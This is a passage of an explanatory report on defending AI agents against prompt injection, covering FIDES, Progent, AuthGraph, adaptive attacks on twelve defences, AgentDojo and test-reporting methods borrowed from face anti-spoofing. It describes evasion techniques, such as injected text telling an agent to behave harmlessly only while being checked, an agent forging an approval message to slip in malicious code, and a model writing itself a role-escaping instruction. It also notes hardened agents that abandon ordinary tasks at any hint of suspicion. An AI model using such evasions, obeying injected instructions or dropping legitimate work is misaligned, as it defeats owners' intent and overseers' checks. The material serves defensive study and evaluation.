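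Sometimes the next action has to depend on an email. For example, the owner might ask the assistant to check the inbox for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can use software to restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. The planning model sees this one-bit answer. A policy can allow this little untrusted information, which amounts to a narrow endorsement written in advance. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and guests into a fixed format, and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. A stranger could make the assistant add a false meeting but could not use the yes or no to make it forward an invoice.

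Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against agents based on GPT-4o. By their own count, which leaves out cases the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The next table shows how much the checks interfered with ordinary work, measured by the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

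| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

So the labels and checks provide the security, and hiding text in variables recovers some of the lost tasks, except in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the model has read untrusted text, so the basic agent lost no tasks there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

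### Progent puts rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without hiding anything from the model. It applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task needs. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Progent checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

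A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. Those proposals could reflect an injection, so Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles questions of logic. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow, and let P′ be the proposed replacement. If

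A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not, and Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve the change. Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink.

For the inbox summary, the first rules would allow reading mail but not sending it. If message 7 then fooled the rule-writing model into proposing permission to send, the solver would flag the proposal as an expansion.

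On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed most of its tasks. But the researchers had every expansion approved automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well a language model wrote and updated the rules. It is weak evidence about the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. Attack success was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so that person would have had few changes to review.

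Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task already requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the rules.

### A small reproduction in 2026

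Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated the Progent experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They took the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's four settings and ran everything three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack tailored to Progent. It presented the malicious action as a routine step that was already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it, and succeeded 2.6% of the time.

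This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an attacker who knows about it. The researchers suspect that the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the low figure reflects a poor attack as much as a good defence. They tried only one handwritten template, and did not optimise the text automatically or look for an attack that needed only tools the rules already allowed. The averages also include the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. On the Slack tasks, attack success fell from 58.3% to 10.8%.

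With this model, protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### "Do what this document asks"

FIDES did poorly on banking partly because many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behaviour, but a user probably wouldn't.

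Suppose the owner says, "Do what the accountant's to-do email asks." The email asks the assistant to file the March invoices in a new folder, send the accountant the largest one, change a supplier's bank details, and follow further instructions on a linked page.

The owner's sentence is a real instruction and an endorsement, and the email only supplies the instruction's content. The accountant's commands don't become real in their own right, so the assistant has to judge how much of the email the owner can have meant to adopt rather than how much the accountant wants done.

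The filing and the invoice are easy to allow, provided the invoice goes to an address the owner already has for the accountant. The endorsement doesn't cover the linked page, because the owner named only the email. If endorsement extended to linked pages, anyone who could edit the page could direct the assistant. For the same reason, an endorsement shouldn't cover next week's email from the same address, or a shared document that somebody has changed since the owner read it.

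The bank details are harder to decide on because they are in the email that the owner named, but the owner may not have read it. A false account number could divert every later payment to that supplier, and a vague phrase is poor evidence that the owner accepted this risk. A well-designed harness would do the filing, send the invoice and ask the owner about the bank details.

Shi and colleagues use a similar case to explain Progent. A user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, and the list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. Progent's first rules allow only a search for Alice's email. Somebody has to approve an expansion of those rules before the agent can read the other emails and post to Slack. This approval turns the user's general endorsement of the to-do list into a specific set of permitted actions. If one of the other emails then tells the agent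 to forward the inbox, sending email would need another expansion.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models infer the limits of an endorsement on their own. In 300 scenarios, a user let somebody direct the agent on one kind of task, and that person then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out between 30% and 36% of these requests. After the models had seen some ordinary requests within the limits, the rate fell to 7% for Claude but only to about 24% for the other two.

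In another test, a colleague's email made one request that the user had authorised and one that the user had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside firm. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, zero and zero. Neither test involved an attacker. Users who delegate should therefore state the limits, and software should enforce the ones that matter.

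### Comparing what happened with what the user authorised

Progent can check that a flight code has the right format, but not where the agent found it. Wang and colleagues' system, AuthGraph, also checks the origin of each value. It builds two graphs, which are diagrams of steps and the links between them.

The first graph shows what the user authorised. A planning model builds it from the user's request and the list of tools, without seeing any tool results, so an injection in those results can't affect it. For each step, the graph lists the expected tool and the permitted source of each sensitive value. The second graph shows what the agent did and where its values seem to have come from. A checker then compares the two graphs.

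In the paper's main example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel. A tampered hotel listing recommends a false flight code, and the agent tries to book it. Booking a flight is an authorised step, so a check on tools alone would allow it. But the first graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the code in those results, so it blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut attack success from 40% to 1%. Without the check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded.

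For tasks that depend on what the agent reads, the planning model can mark a step after which it will plan again, and list in advance the tools the new plan may use. If a user then endorses an email's instructions by saying "do what the email asks", the email can influence the next steps only through the listed tools.

Within those tools, AuthGraph gives little protection, and Wang and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a software project and says that her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has edited the file to say the agent should invite another address instead. The tool is the same as in an honest run, and the address comes from the permitted source. Wang and colleagues regard this as a consequence of the user's decision to trust the folder, and they leave such cases out of their results. About 40% of the tasks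 in AgentDyn involve this kind of trust, although only 2 of 60 samples were attacks that AuthGraph missed.

The argument correctly describes what AuthGraph can detect, but the attack is still a prompt injection. The user trusted the folder to supply *Alice's* address, not to change who was invited. The agent obeyed a depicted instruction in the file that contradicted the user's real one. A stricter endorsement could cover the file's facts but not its commands, though enforcing it would again require a way to tell the two apart. If Alice is already in the user's contacts, checking the address against them would be simpler.

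AuthGraph also relies more on language models than its use of graphs might suggest. When the checker can't find a value by matching text, it uses a model to read the raw tool result, which may contain text written to influence that model.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

All these systems depend on somebody assigning the first labels correctly. They normally trust the user's messages, including pasted snippets. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data without a label as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more work.

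The experiments largely avoid this difficulty. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This tests the rules cleanly, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know where the next attack will appear. Signatures can reliably label commands from the owner's phone, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust a shared folder, a colleague's calendar entry or another agent's report.

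### Leaks and false summaries

Rules about data can miss information that an agent's behaviour gives away. Suppose a program opens one web page if an invoice is above $10,000 and another if it is not. Neither call contains any secret data, but whoever runs the pages learns something about the invoice. Security researchers call this a side channel. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either. Costa and colleagues explain that guaranteeing their absence would practically forbid an agent from taking publicly visible actions after it had read anything secret. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, notes that several data flows, each permitted by CaMeL, can combine into one that should not be permitted.

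None of these systems stops message 7 from putting false information into the summary that the owner reads. If the summary gives a false bank account for the accountant and the owner then types an order to pay into it, neither these rules nor a signature would prevent the payment.

### Work that no plan can foresee

The most serious practical objection is that many tasks can't be planned before the agent starts reading. Wang and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, using GPT-4o with no attack present. The agent completed 53% of the tasks undefended, 51% with AuthGraph, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. CaMeL stopped all of AgentDyn's attacks, but this means very little because the agent completed no tasks with it even when there was no attack.

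Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since a window may open in the wrong place or a button may not respond. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model prepare for such events in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object on more general grounds. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is genuine, a system that lets nothing in the email influence a payment will block a refund that should go through. If the agent sees the same evidence whether the approval is genuine or forged, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It then pays a fraudster with probability p and refuses an honest employee with probability 1 − p, so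 any change that lowers one probability raises the other.

The proof doesn't show that an agent will always face such a pair of cases. Whether it does depends on what it can verify. If the harness can look up the approval in the department's own records, the evidence differs between the two cases, and the decision to pay can be based on the record instead of the email.

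## How to test a defence

Suppose two companies each offer a filter for the inbox assistant. One reports that 2% of attacks got through, and the other reports 5%. These figures don't show which filter is better, because the first company may have sent one attack a thousand times while the second hired experts to break its filter. Face recognition testers have the same problem, and ISO/IEC has standardised both the error rates they report and the warnings that go with them.

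### Three error rates

The first rate measures how often the attack detector misses an attack. Testers calculate it separately for each attack species *s*, and the standard calls it the attack presentation classification error rate:

APCER(s) = attacks of species s that the detector classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of species s

The second, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, measures false alarms:

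BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

The third, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, covers the whole system, including the matcher:

IAPAR(s) = impostor attacks of species s that the system accepts ÷ all impostor attacks of species s

A printed photo can get past the detector and still be too blurred for the matcher to accept, so IAPAR can be much lower than APCER. The table shows what all three measures mean for the inbox assistant.

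| Biometric rate | For the inbox assistant |
|---|---|
| APCER | The share of one species of false instruction that the filter lets through |
| BPCER | The share of harmless emails that the filter flags |
| IAPAR | The share of attempts with one species after which the assistant carries out the attacker's task (the attack success rate) |

Suppose a tester sends 100 emails containing forged reasoning. The filter misses 40, the model obeys 10 of those, and the harness blocks 7 of the 10 resulting tool calls. The filter's APCER is 40%, but the attack success rate is 3%. A company buying only the filter needs to know its APCER, while the assistant's owner cares about the attack success rate. The tester has to measure both on the same emails, because rewriting a command to get past the filter may also make the model less likely to obey it.

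A genuine presentation is harder to define. For a camera it is a real user standing in front of it, while for the filter it is any harmless email, including a newsletter that asks readers to confirm their address or a security report that quotes an attack. If none of the harmless emails in the test contain commands, the measured BPCER will be too low.

The assistant as a whole can also fail the owner, by not finishing an honest task. The biometric counterpart is the false reject rate, or FRR, and the 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that combines it with successful attacks:

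RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

An assistant that refuses everything stops every attack but also refuses every legitimate request, so its two error rates add up to 100%, the same total as an assistant that obeys every instruction. Because the sum counts a refused summary and a leaked inbox as equally bad, a tester should publish both rates.

ISO/IEC also defines a separate rate for attacks that get no response, such as a fake finger so poor that the fingerprint reader doesn't register it. Similarly, an agent can finish its work without opening message 7, which contains the injected command. Counting that attempt as a failed attack would overstate how well the defence works, because the agent never read the command.

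### One weak species out of ten

The standard illustrates the danger of averages with two detectors, each tested on ten attack species.

| | System 1 misses | System 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each of species 1 to 9 | 0% | 15% |
| Species 10 | 100% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 15% |
| Worst species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but once attackers learn about species 10, they can get past System 1 every time, so a security analysis would rank it lower. ISO/IEC adds that System 1 is the better choice if something else keeps attackers from using species 10. A guard beside the camera might stop someone wearing a conspicuous mask. An inbox has no such guard, and a stranger can send one email of each species in a few minutes.

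System 2 does not hold up well either if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

A tester can also lower a system's average error without improving the system. Suppose the tester presents each species 100 times, and System 1 misses 100 attacks out of 1,000. If the tester adds another 1,000 attacks of species 1, all of which System 1 catches, System 1's average error falls from 10% to 5%. Researchers do this unintentionally when they collect thousands of injections that use the same trick in different words.

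### What a measured rate proves

Besides warning that error rates for one set of artefacts may not hold for another, ISO/IEC notes that an error rate above zero proves only that a species of artefact can succeed, since a tester with more practice might do better with the same materials. It adds that a small change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and that two laboratories may not reproduce each other's results. Testing also requires many presentations, because the number needed for a sound estimate grows in proportion to the number of species.

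All of this applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, since developers replace the underlying model every few months. A measured attack success rate is best treated as a minimum, because a competent attacker can do at least that well. The standard suggests assuming that attackers always use the best fakes available, then rating how hard those fakes are to make.

That rating is called attack potential. ISO/IEC defines it as a measure of an attacker's capability, given their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The approach comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which evaluators grade an attack by such things as the time, skill and equipment it takes. A tester can then report the error rate for the worst species that an attacker of a given level could manage:

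APCER at level L = the highest APCER(s) among species within level L

A printed photo takes little time, skill or equipment, whereas a silicone mask of a particular person takes money and a skilled maker. For text, the number of attempts replaces time, and computing power and access to the model replace equipment. Skill ranges from copying a published template to designing an attack on one defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who see only the model's output, those who also see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who have its weights. As with camera-bypass attacks, the grades can fall over time. For text, this happens because anyone can copy a successful attack for free once its inventor has published it.

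### AgentDojo and its successors

Many of the attack success rates in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which agents do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. A test case runs as follows:

1. The software pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.
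2. It inserts the attack at a place where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.
3. The agent works on the user's task with simulated tools.
4. Ordinary code inspects the result, for example by checking whether an email went out or money moved.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings and points out that the checks in the fourth step don't rely on a language model to judge success, which would be unreliable. AgentDojo also runs each attacker's task as an ordinary user request to see whether the agent can do it at all.

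AgentDojo's developers described it as an environment for designing new attacks, "not a static test suite", and acknowledged that its built-in attacks were relatively simple. Many researchers have used it as a static test suite anyway. If a defence stops the built-in templates, its attack success rate is near zero, but that may mean only that the templates are old. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved less robust on other datasets and attacks, and offers a shared platform for such comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI had trained a model to find attacks automatically.

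Other projects extend AgentDojo. One of them, a US government version called *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal data in bulk and a command-line setting in which the attacker tries to get code to run. NIST concluded from its own experiments on hijacking agents that shared tests need to keep expanding and to adapt to the system being tested.

Tests also have to vary where the attack enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings, using two attack surfaces, to check whether comparisons between models stay the same when the surface changes. In the benchmark from Scale Labs' *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, the agent asks the user to clarify a task, and the attack arrives in the answer, perhaps because the user copied it from a document. A test that puts every attack in a tool result would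 miss this. Agents that pass current security tests were vulnerable here, and for several models attacks succeeded ten times as often.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

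In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how well each works on the defended system, and uses the best to propose more. In the version the researchers used most against agents, a language model wrote the texts. At each step it received earlier attempts, along with the agent's responses and scores from a second model, and it could query the target up to 800 times. Another version trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to favour texts that score well.

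Three defences rely on the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The search succeeded over 95% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching in most of the models tested. RPO adds optimised text to block jailbreaks, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.

Three other defences train the model. Attacks on StruQ always succeeded, mostly by imitating a system prompt. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with these attacks, in line with the later results of Chen and colleagues. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, failed every time.

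Four of the defences are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts read like routine company procedures and contained nothing openly hostile.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel is a form of known-answer detection, the test that asks a model to repeat a hidden code. The attack evaded it by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how MELON works. When a description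 of the defence was added, the search soon found texts instructing the agent to act harmlessly whenever it was only summarising, and success rose to 95%.

The next table gives AgentDojo results for two models. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive attack is the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done, no attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack |
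|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI's filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any new defence tested on that model with that attack would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate, whether or not it worked. A test needs an attack that succeeds against the undefended model often enough for a defence to show an improvement.

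PIGuard looks like the strongest defence for Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some of the apparent security probably comes from the agent doing less.

Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini than the headline rate of over 90%. They succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with spotlighting, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The size of that drop is uncertain because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

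They left out CaMeL and similar designs because in most of their test cases the agent's plan is fixed before it reads the attacker's text, so the attack can't succeed. Zero successful attacks in those cases would show only that the design works as described. They suggest testing such designs on tasks in which the plan does depend on outside data.

Automated scoring also caused problems. When its score depended on how likely StruQ's model was to output a certain word, the attacking model learned to repeat that word many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score without testing the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

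### A contest with over 500 people

The researchers also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user's task with an attacker's task in AgentDojo. Participants wrote the text to insert, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter texts earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

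On the 29 test cases that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on every case, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case and the program had only one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 cases, one did better than the program, at 75%, and the other two did worse.

The contest also shows that the success rate of submissions is a misleading measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, participants beat every challenge defended by MELON, though only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably did not help the attackers. The two groups of submissions came from different mixtures of people and ideas, and one participant who sends a failing text fifty times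 lowers the overall rate.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred, so a test should count how many cases fall within a given number of attempts. The success rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

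P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured curve starts close to it and then falls well below.

This pattern would appear if some cases were easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on half the cases and never on the other half. The overall success rate is then 5% after one attempt, 33% after ten and 50% after a hundred. At that point the attacker has broken all the weak cases, and more attempts of the same kind achieve nothing. The resistant cases withstand repeated attempts, but the average describes neither group. A user whose daily work is one of the weak cases has far less protection than 4.7% suggests.

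The same model looks much safer in a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, where 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for the weakest model. Attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is harder than hijacking it alone, and the attempts included everyone's failed experiments. The gap between 0.5% and 4.7% is consistent with ISO/IEC's warning about different tests. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sent the same email to 10,000 firms would hijack about 50 agents.

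The formula can also err in the other direction, because an attacker who learns from each failure does not make independent attempts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had a program try to extract three secrets from a system prompt, with ten attacks in each round. None of the five common defences they tested had fully broken after 25 rounds, but all five eventually did, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. The attacker's scores stayed near zero for most of each run and then jumped to nearly the maximum in a single round, so a tester who stopped early would have seen little warning.

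These were direct attacks on a chatbot with its safety filters turned off, and most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. Their strongest claim is that a filter on the model's output, which blocks any reply containing parts of the system prompt, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring program detected leaks by searching for the same kind of matching text, so the filter could hardly fail, and a secret spelled backwards might have escaped both. When they removed this filter and ran the other five defences together, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments, even though each of the five had failed on its own. That result is weaker than zero leaks but more informative, because the defences could have failed the test.

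### Seven thousand attacks with few ideas

A long search for injections can still try only a narrow range of them. In the study behind Zorz's warning about repeated attacks, from November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two programs that learn to write injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. *PISmith* (2026) introduced the program of the same name, which reached 95% on GPT-5-nano, where every fixed attack failed. The paper gives PISmith's results at both one and ten attempts but those of the fixed attacks at only one, so the fair comparison is at one attempt.

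The researchers ran both programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

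A difference of eight tasks could be chance, though it is somewhat more convincing because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried. Simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against the unprotected model, so the 47.5% and 27.5% rates describe the model's known weak spots, not its average behaviour.

Each program probably found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task, and then reused it with new wording. Both programs get a reward for variety, but the reward measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed the program earning this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

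The team's system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives extra reward for new techniques. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the small models trained with it. Attackers who kept rewriting their texts over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%). The researchers checked this because agents hardened in standard ways can learn to stop work whenever something looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

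### What a test report should include

A buyer comparing two defences for the inbox assistant could ask each seller for the following.

**Results for each species.** The report should list how the attacker made each kind of false instruction and where it entered the agent, with a separate success rate for each combination and the worst one in plain view. Ten thousand rewordings of a trick belong on one line. The number of attempts matters even when none succeeds. After zero successes in n independent attempts, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

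3 ÷ n

If 300 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1%. Testing ten kinds of attack to this standard takes 3,000 attempts. The limit applies only to further attacks of the same kind, not to an attacker who changes method.

**Kinds of attack held out of development.** Developers should leave at least one kind of attack out of everything they use to build, train or tune the defence, and report the result for that kind separately. Ideally they repeat the test with a different kind left out each time, as some face anti-spoofing researchers do. Without such a test, they would miss a gap like the one Edelman and colleagues found between misleading content and forged markers. Once developers have used the result to improve the defence, that kind of attack is no longer held out, and they need another.

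An adaptive attack could mean five minutes with a chatbot or a week on a hundred processors, so a useful report describes the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts per case, the computing power, whether the attacker knew how the defence worked, and what feedback it received. It also shows the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether that rate was still rising when the test stopped. The limits on the attacker should match those in the product. If the harness blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the tester can apply that rule, as long as the simulated attacker can also open new accounts, as a real one would. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for outsiders to try.

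**Refusals of legitimate tasks.** The report should give the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence when nobody is attacking, at the same settings used for the attack results. If a seller measures security at a strict setting and usefulness at a lenient one, the buyer can't get both results at once. Some tasks should involve emails that quote commands harmlessly, and others should involve documents whose instructions the owner has endorsed, such as the accountant's to-do list.

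The tester should have the user ask directly for each of the attacker's tasks, with everything else unchanged. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), which bases its method on a study of 14 models, also proposes isolating single variables in adaptive tests. Edelman and colleagues divided the success rate for injected requests by the rate for the same requests from the user. This ratio helps distinguish an assistant that resists injected requests from one that doesn't do the tasks for anyone. If the assistant is merely bad at the tasks, putting a more capable model in the same harness could sharply raise the attack success rate even if the attacks stay the same.

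## Where the comparison with faces breaks down

The case for borrowing from face recognition is an argument from analogy:

1. A face recognition system can mistake a likeness for the person, and an agent can mistake a depicted instruction for a real one.
2. In both fields, detectors that learned from known fakes have often failed on new ones.
3. So the methods that helped face recognition should also help agents.

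The first premise is right about the outcome but gives only part of the cause, since a bare command can succeed without imitating anybody. The second premise has exceptions, such as the detectors that caught most nylon masks even though they weren't trained on any.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the methods worked on faces because of something that text shares. Similar problems can have different causes and need different remedies. Anti-spoofing works, as far as it does, because copies of a face have physical flaws, good fakes are expensive, and every attack involves a false or disguised face. A face lock also has to check little more than whether the right person is there. Each of these conditions is doubtful for text, although agents have one large advantage over cameras.

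### Copies without flaws

A copied sentence has none of the ink dots or pixels that give away a copied face, so a detector that looks only at the text has to treat it like the original. If the detector flags the sentence with probability q, it raises a false alarm on a share q of the originals and misses a share 1 − q of the copies. The two error rates add up to

q + (1 − q) = 1

whatever q is. Random guessing does just as well, and more training data can't improve on it.

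The best reply is that nobody has to use a detector this way. A filter on incoming mail never sees the owner's commands, so it only has to find emails that contain commands for the assistant. But the filter then relies on the harness to identify which text came from outside, and legitimate outside text also contains commands. Willison imagines a software package whose setup notes include an instruction for the agent to download some files with a certain tool before running the tests. Many legitimate packages have notes like that, and the wording can be identical when the tool is malicious.

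A passive detector can still measure how a text is constructed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, sort injections into six classes by what they manipulate, such as the apparent source of the text or the reason to comply. They used an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, to represent each attack's construction but not its request. Software then grouped the attacks without using the class labels. Agreement between the groups and the classes was about halfway between chance and perfect.

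Forged roles and disguised characters therefore leave traces, a little like the grain in a printed photo. Every printed photo has that grain, but an attacker can avoid forgery and make the request sound routine, as in many of the successful texts in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

A fake face also loses its flaws when the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the image in digitally. The contrast is therefore between a physical sensor and a digital channel, and nearly all the text an agent reads arrives through digital channels.

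### What the harness knows about the source

Agents have a large advantage over cameras because the harness can look up the source of a text, while a camera has to infer the source of a face from the picture.

Damianakis and Psounis summarise AI vendors' documents on which parts of the input have authority. According to these documents, tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents and text quoted inside a user's message have none. A harness can identify the first four from its own records, but not the quoted text, because it arrives as part of the user's message.

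Shared documents cause the same problem on a larger scale, since a file's record usually shows who saved it, not who first wrote each sentence. Willison describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy found in 2026. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot may follow the instructions and copy them into the new document, which can spread them further when it is used as a source. The new file's record correctly names a colleague as the author, though the colleague never wrote the hidden instructions.

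When several agents are at work, it becomes unclear who counts as the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a request may come from the user, a third party, another agent or a skill file, which holds saved instructions for a kind of task. Agents can also forge messages to each other. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to Willison, it posted a fake bot message for the next AI agent to read, claiming that the code had been approved and was waiting to be added.

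A single agent can lose track of sources even without an attacker. When a long job fills the model's input, the harness has the model summarise the work so far and then continue from the summary. OpenAI found that a model in training had added an instruction to its summary, telling itself to consider itself free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw this extremely rarely, and the instruction had no visible effect on the model's work. But any such summary mixes the owner's request with material from web pages and the model's own additions, and the harness records only that the model wrote it.

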